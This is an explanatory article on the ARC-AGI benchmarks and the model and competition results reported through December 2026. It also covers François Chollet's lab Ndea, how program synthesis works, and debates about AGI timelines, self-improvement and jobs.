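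OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness for a total of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter for $18,817. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised only the 99.9% score. Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an enormous gain for two months.

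The adapter score seems to be the better guide to what a model can do, because the adapter gives the model no information about the games, and the people who set the baseline could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies, and it also measures how well a model chooses what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

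With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, found this vindicating, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that the score did not prove AGI. ARC Prize also said that Astra was not AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

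### The results of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams in the offline competition had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) described this as the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that Chen won about $450,000, including awards for papers, and that the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus.

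This result may matter more to ARC Prize's original purpose than any commercial model's score. The organisers promised in 2024 to keep the grand prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that reached 85%. The winning programs run without the internet, and anyone can download and study them.

A separate ARC-AGI-3 competition offered $700,000 for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. Tufa Labs came closest with 72.56%. It had already won a mid-year prize with an agent called The Duck (ARC Prize, 2026). The Duck ran a small open model, Qwen 3.6, on Kaggle's machines. It stored the game state in Python variables, and the model wrote and ran short programs to examine the board, test an idea or choose a move. The team found that the model did worse with hand-built tools than when it improvised.

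Participation had also grown. The two competitions drew 8,466 teams between them, and researchers submitted 708 papers, up from 90 in 2025 and 47 in 2024.

Commercial models had by then almost exhausted all three tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Only the standard harness still separated the leading models clearly on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
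|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapters, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points when both models must rely on their own notes.

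ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

### Are the goalposts moving?

Critics of the series object that whenever AI passes a test that supposedly required general intelligence, ARC Prize says this was not AGI after all and releases a harder test. AI systems are also saturating the tests faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, until o3. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, a year after ARC-AGI-2, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier versions as effectively saturated. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, if the adapter score counts.

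The foundation's answer is that no single version was ever supposed to mark the arrival of AGI. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each new version has to test what AI still cannot do. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In an interview on the third version's launch day, summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop already described yearly releases up to a fifth version.

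This is a good defence against the charge of changing the definition after the fact. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, so passing any one test is not enough. But the organisers did move the grand prize from ARC-AGI-1 to the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, before anyone had claimed it, so the 85% threshold that Chen's program passed was harder to reach than the one announced in 2024.

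Chollet's end point is also hard to apply. If the foundation fails to find a task that people can do and AI cannot, there may be no such task, or nobody may have thought of it yet. High scores therefore cannot establish that a system is AGI, although a low score on a fair harness can show that it is not.

Every version of ARC-AGI so far has used tasks that ordinary people can solve without training, which made the failures of AI striking. This may be even harder to maintain in ARC-AGI-4, because having a new idea is difficult for most people too. Unless the designers find inventions that come easily to people, a low score on ARC-AGI-4 will be weaker evidence of a gap between humans and machines than a low score on the earlier versions was.

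## Leaving Google, founding Ndea and his public views since 2024

In mid-November 2024, Chollet wrote on X that he was leaving Google "to go start a new company with a friend", as Neowin's *Google loses yet another AI pioneer as Keras creator leaves* reported. He mentioned no disagreement with Google. On Hacker News, he denied that Anthropic or another AI company had poached him.

In Google's farewell, Jia and Amatriain gave no reason for Chollet's departure, but wrote that he would keep contributing to Keras and overseeing its roadmap. According to The Decoder, Jeff Carpenter took over the Keras team inside Google, and Chollet called him an ideal successor.

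### Ndea and its aims

Chollet and his friend Mike Knoop announced their research lab, Ndea, in January 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Knoop was stepping down as Zapier's head of AI. The name sounds like "idea" with an "n" in front and alludes to the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). Deep learning is supposed to provide the intuition, while program synthesis, an automatic search for programs, is supposed to provide the logic.

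Ndea aims to build AGI and use it to run "a factory for rapid scientific advancement". The founders hope to fit the next 100 years of scientific progress into 50 years, or perhaps 10, though they call their chance of success "low, but not zero". About a year after its launch, Ndea joined the Winter 2026 batch at Y Combinator, which invests in startups and advises them in groups. Y Combinator's page *Ndea* lists a team of 15.

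This ambition is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2017 essay, in which he argued that better brains alone would change little because science has so many other bottlenecks. A century of progress in ten years would be a tenfold speed-up. That need not be an intelligence explosion, since a one-time gain can level off, but it is a much larger effect than his comparison with a faster conveyor belt suggests.

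### How program synthesis works

Suppose a system sees three examples, 1→3, 2→5 and 3→7, and has to find the rule. A simple program synthesiser has a list of basic operations and tries combinations of them, shortest first:

```
add 2                 1→3   2→4           fails on the second example
triple                1→3   2→6           fails on the second example
double                1→2                 fails on the first example
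double, then add 1    1→3   2→5   3→7     fits
```

The answer is 2x + 1, which works as well for 1,000 as for 3, the largest input in the examples. A neural network trained on the same three pairs would adjust its weights until its outputs came close to 3, 5 and 7. It could still be far off at 1,000, because the training doesn't force its curve to stay straight that far out.

Longer programs also fit the examples. One is 2x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the product at the end is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. When x is 4, this program gives 15, while 2x + 1 gives 9. There is no way to tell from the examples which is right, so program synthesisers usually prefer the shortest program that fits.

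The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 20 possible operations at each of six steps, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, programs. With ten steps, there are about ten trillion. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, doesn't help directly because it relies on small changes to a weight having small effects, while replacing one operation in a program can turn a nearly correct answer into nonsense.

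*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), published two weeks before Chollet left Google, argues for guiding the search with a neural network. In the example, a network trained on earlier problems could use the examples and the steps chosen so far to rank the 20 operations by how promising they seem. If the search keeps only the best three at each step, 3⁶ = 729 programs remain. The computer can run all of these and check them exactly, so a bad guess by the network wastes time but cannot make a wrong program fit.

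However, the search fails if the network leaves out an operation that the solution needs. If the right operation is among the top three 95% of the time, independently at each step, the search finds a given six-step program only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and a ten-step program about 60% of the time. The approach therefore depends heavily on how well the network picks operations and on keeping programs short.

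A system can keep its programs short by saving useful pieces. If it has already solved problems with two three-step routines, it can add each routine to its list as a single operation. A six-step program made of those two routines then has only two steps, and there are 22² = 484 two-step programs to try. DreamCoder, an influential system by Kevin Ellis of Cornell and colleagues, builds a library this way.

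Ndea argues against relying on deep learning alone, saying that neural networks need too much data and reflect only what their training data contained. The founders compared program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, just before it took off. They acknowledged that every leading AI lab had started to explore the technique, but said most labs saw it as a small component of AGI. Ndea considers it as important as deep learning.

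### What Ndea has released

By December 2026 Ndea had no known research paper, software or product of its own. Its main public output is *Abstract Synthesis*, a podcast in which researchers discuss their papers on program synthesis. Most guests work outside Ndea.

One guest, Céline Hocquette, is a researcher at Ndea. Her paper *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis* presents a method that breaks each example given to a system into many small facts, rather than treating it as one large input and one large output. A coloured grid, for instance, could become a list of statements such as "the cell in row 2, column 3 is red". The system may then need only a short rule about single cells, whereas a program that builds the whole grid would be long.

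In February 2026 Ndea advertised for someone to work on "search guidance" and described its system as the most advanced in program synthesis, but published no results that outsiders could check. On a Y Combinator podcast that spring, Chollet said the lab was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", which it calls Symbolic Descent. The name suggests a counterpart to gradient descent that improves a program instead of a set of weights, but Ndea has not explained how it works.

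"Alternative" is a stronger word than the founders used in January 2025, when they spoke of merging the two methods. The change may be mostly in emphasis, since Ndea asked for deep learning experience in the job advertisement and still describes its method as "deep learning-guided".

### Is the technical bet paying off?

Ndea has no results to judge, so the best evidence on Chollet's ideas comes from other people's systems. Some of it supports his view that programs are a good way to represent a new problem.

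In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a system could get on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples with few errors. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot also keeps many possible answers and estimates how likely each one is, and people can read every step of its reasoning.

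AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each, using about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA's winning 2025 entry scored 24.03% at about 5,700 times the cost per task, but it was tested on private tasks, whereas AlexNot's designers could look at the public ones. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVIDIA's neural program, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. A second version of AlexNot rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements, which is closer to the scientific work Ndea aims to do.

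These results show that symbolic search can run on very little compute and can find solutions that a neural network misses, but not that it can compete on its own with the best systems, which now solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger themselves reject a return to purely symbolic AI.

The stronger evidence comes from large models. GPT-6 Astra, whose shorthand for game rules Marcus found vindicating, also wrote real programs when ARC Prize tested it in a set-up that let it run code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way around. It then added one for combat, one for the moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

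Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) required models to work this way in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has a model decide which parts of the screen are objects and then write the game's rules as a program. It tests the program against everything that has happened so far, revises it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33% on ARC Prize's harness. Two of Anthropic's models together reached 99%. The researchers reran the games that had gone badly and kept the higher score, which inflates these totals somewhat but cannot account for most of such a large gain.

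Chollet was right that it helps to describe an unfamiliar problem with an explicit program and check it against the evidence, and Schema and Astra support him on this. But they undermine Ndea's claim that the path to AGI does not run through "incremental improvements to existing methods". LLMs that companies have improved step by step now write the best programs, and they do so without the purpose-built search that Ndea is developing.

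Chollet could reply that today's models are no longer the LLMs he criticised. He had already distinguished o3 from plain LLMs in December 2024. The reply has some merit, since today's models test and revise a great deal while they work on a task. But the change happened inside the companies that already had the large models, which leaves less room for a separate lab of 15 people.

Ndea's remaining argument is efficiency. Astra uses few moves, which suggests that it no longer needs more experience of a new game than people do. But under Chollet's definition, its enormous earlier training counts against it. Astra was also expensive to run, while the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity. If Ndea could get similar results from a few examples on cheap hardware, that would be a major achievement even if LLMs had solved the same problems first.

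Others have made similar bets. Scientific American called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, the field's hottest buzzword.

### LLMs and the road to AGI

In a 2024 interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. The concern is that one successful method can take the money and researchers that might have produced a better one.

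A delay of that size is hard to believe given the record since then, although nobody can check what would have happened without OpenAI. OpenAI built the first system to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and the first to pass 99% on ARC-AGI-3. LLMs also gave program synthesis its first model that can write plausible code for almost any problem. The complaint is more plausible in a weaker form, that other approaches might be further along today if they had received more of the money.

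Despite the disagreement, Chollet appeared on stage with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the launch party for ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. They discussed when AI labs would score above 85% on the new test. Astra scored above 85% that September with the provider adapter.

Chollet made a more specific prediction on Hacker News in November 2024, when he said that ARC would be solved "within a couple of years". Someone had extended the trend in competition scores and estimated that they would reach the 85% target between late 2025 and mid-2026, and Chollet said this roughly matched his own timeline. OpenAI's o3 preview passed 85% about five weeks later, though outside the competition's rules.

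In the same answer he said that the first system to solve ARC would probably not be AGI, because it might be specialised in that kind of puzzle. He expected its architecture to lead to AGI "after a few iterations", but gave no year. He described AGI as a system able to solve new scientific problems in any field. He distinguished between solving ARC and reaching AGI before o3's result, so the distinction was not an attempt to explain that result away.

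Mathematics is now the hardest case for Ndea's claim that deep learning "crumbles when faced with open-ended problems". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, covers the proof that Anthropic's Claude and Alpöge completed in November 2026. The proof could not have been in Claude's training data, because nobody had found one. A defender of Ndea could point out that the problem was well defined, and that the lab's stated goal includes computers that pose new problems. That distinction is fair, but it supports a much narrower criticism than the one Ndea made in 2025.

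### Self-improving AI and jobs

Chollet also said on Hacker News that his 2017 arguments against an intelligence explosion were "still valid". He accepted that AGI would improve itself to some extent, but expected diminishing returns, partly because of limits outside the AI. He said that intelligence without a body or the autonomy to act is "just a tool in human hands", which could be dangerous like other powerful technologies but would not be a new species hostile to people.

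That last argument depends heavily on the condition about autonomy, and whether the condition is met depends on what developers choose to build. Many now build agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Astra's game-playing is a harmless example, since Astra explored, set itself goals and wrote its own tools without instructions.

Yudkowsky, Chollet's opponent in the 2017 dispute, saw the Riemann proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". He noted that a week earlier, forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

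The argument has a weak point that favours Chollet. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but testing a new training method may take a large and expensive experiment. That may slow self-improvement, though perhaps not enough to make it safe.

In July 2026, Chollet's position was that current AI would not cause mass unemployment. That month Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, published *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he had given at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Narayanan, who is sceptical of dramatic forecasts, agreed that no lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he expected future jobs to be "radically different" and to demand a lot of adaptation. Workers could therefore go through a painful upheaval even if Chollet is right that current AI will not cause mass unemployment.

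The claim also covers only "current AI". ARC-AGI-3 scores rose between July and November, so a claim about AI in July is weak evidence about the AI that employers could buy by the end of the year.

### Reaction to the models of late 2026

Chollet and Knoop reviewed ARC Prize's September report on Astra before publication, and it is the best guide to Chollet's view of the autumn's results. The report called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and called Astra AGI. Marcus challenged him, predicting that the model would do best where its answers are easy to verify and have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

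ARC Prize also admitted in the report that it had been wrong to expect a lasting gap between models and people in the number of moves they needed. Leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. The concession was significant because the foundation had designed its scoring around that gap.

ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that produces AI. A good test of self-improvement could provide evidence for or against the argument in Chollet's 2017 essay.
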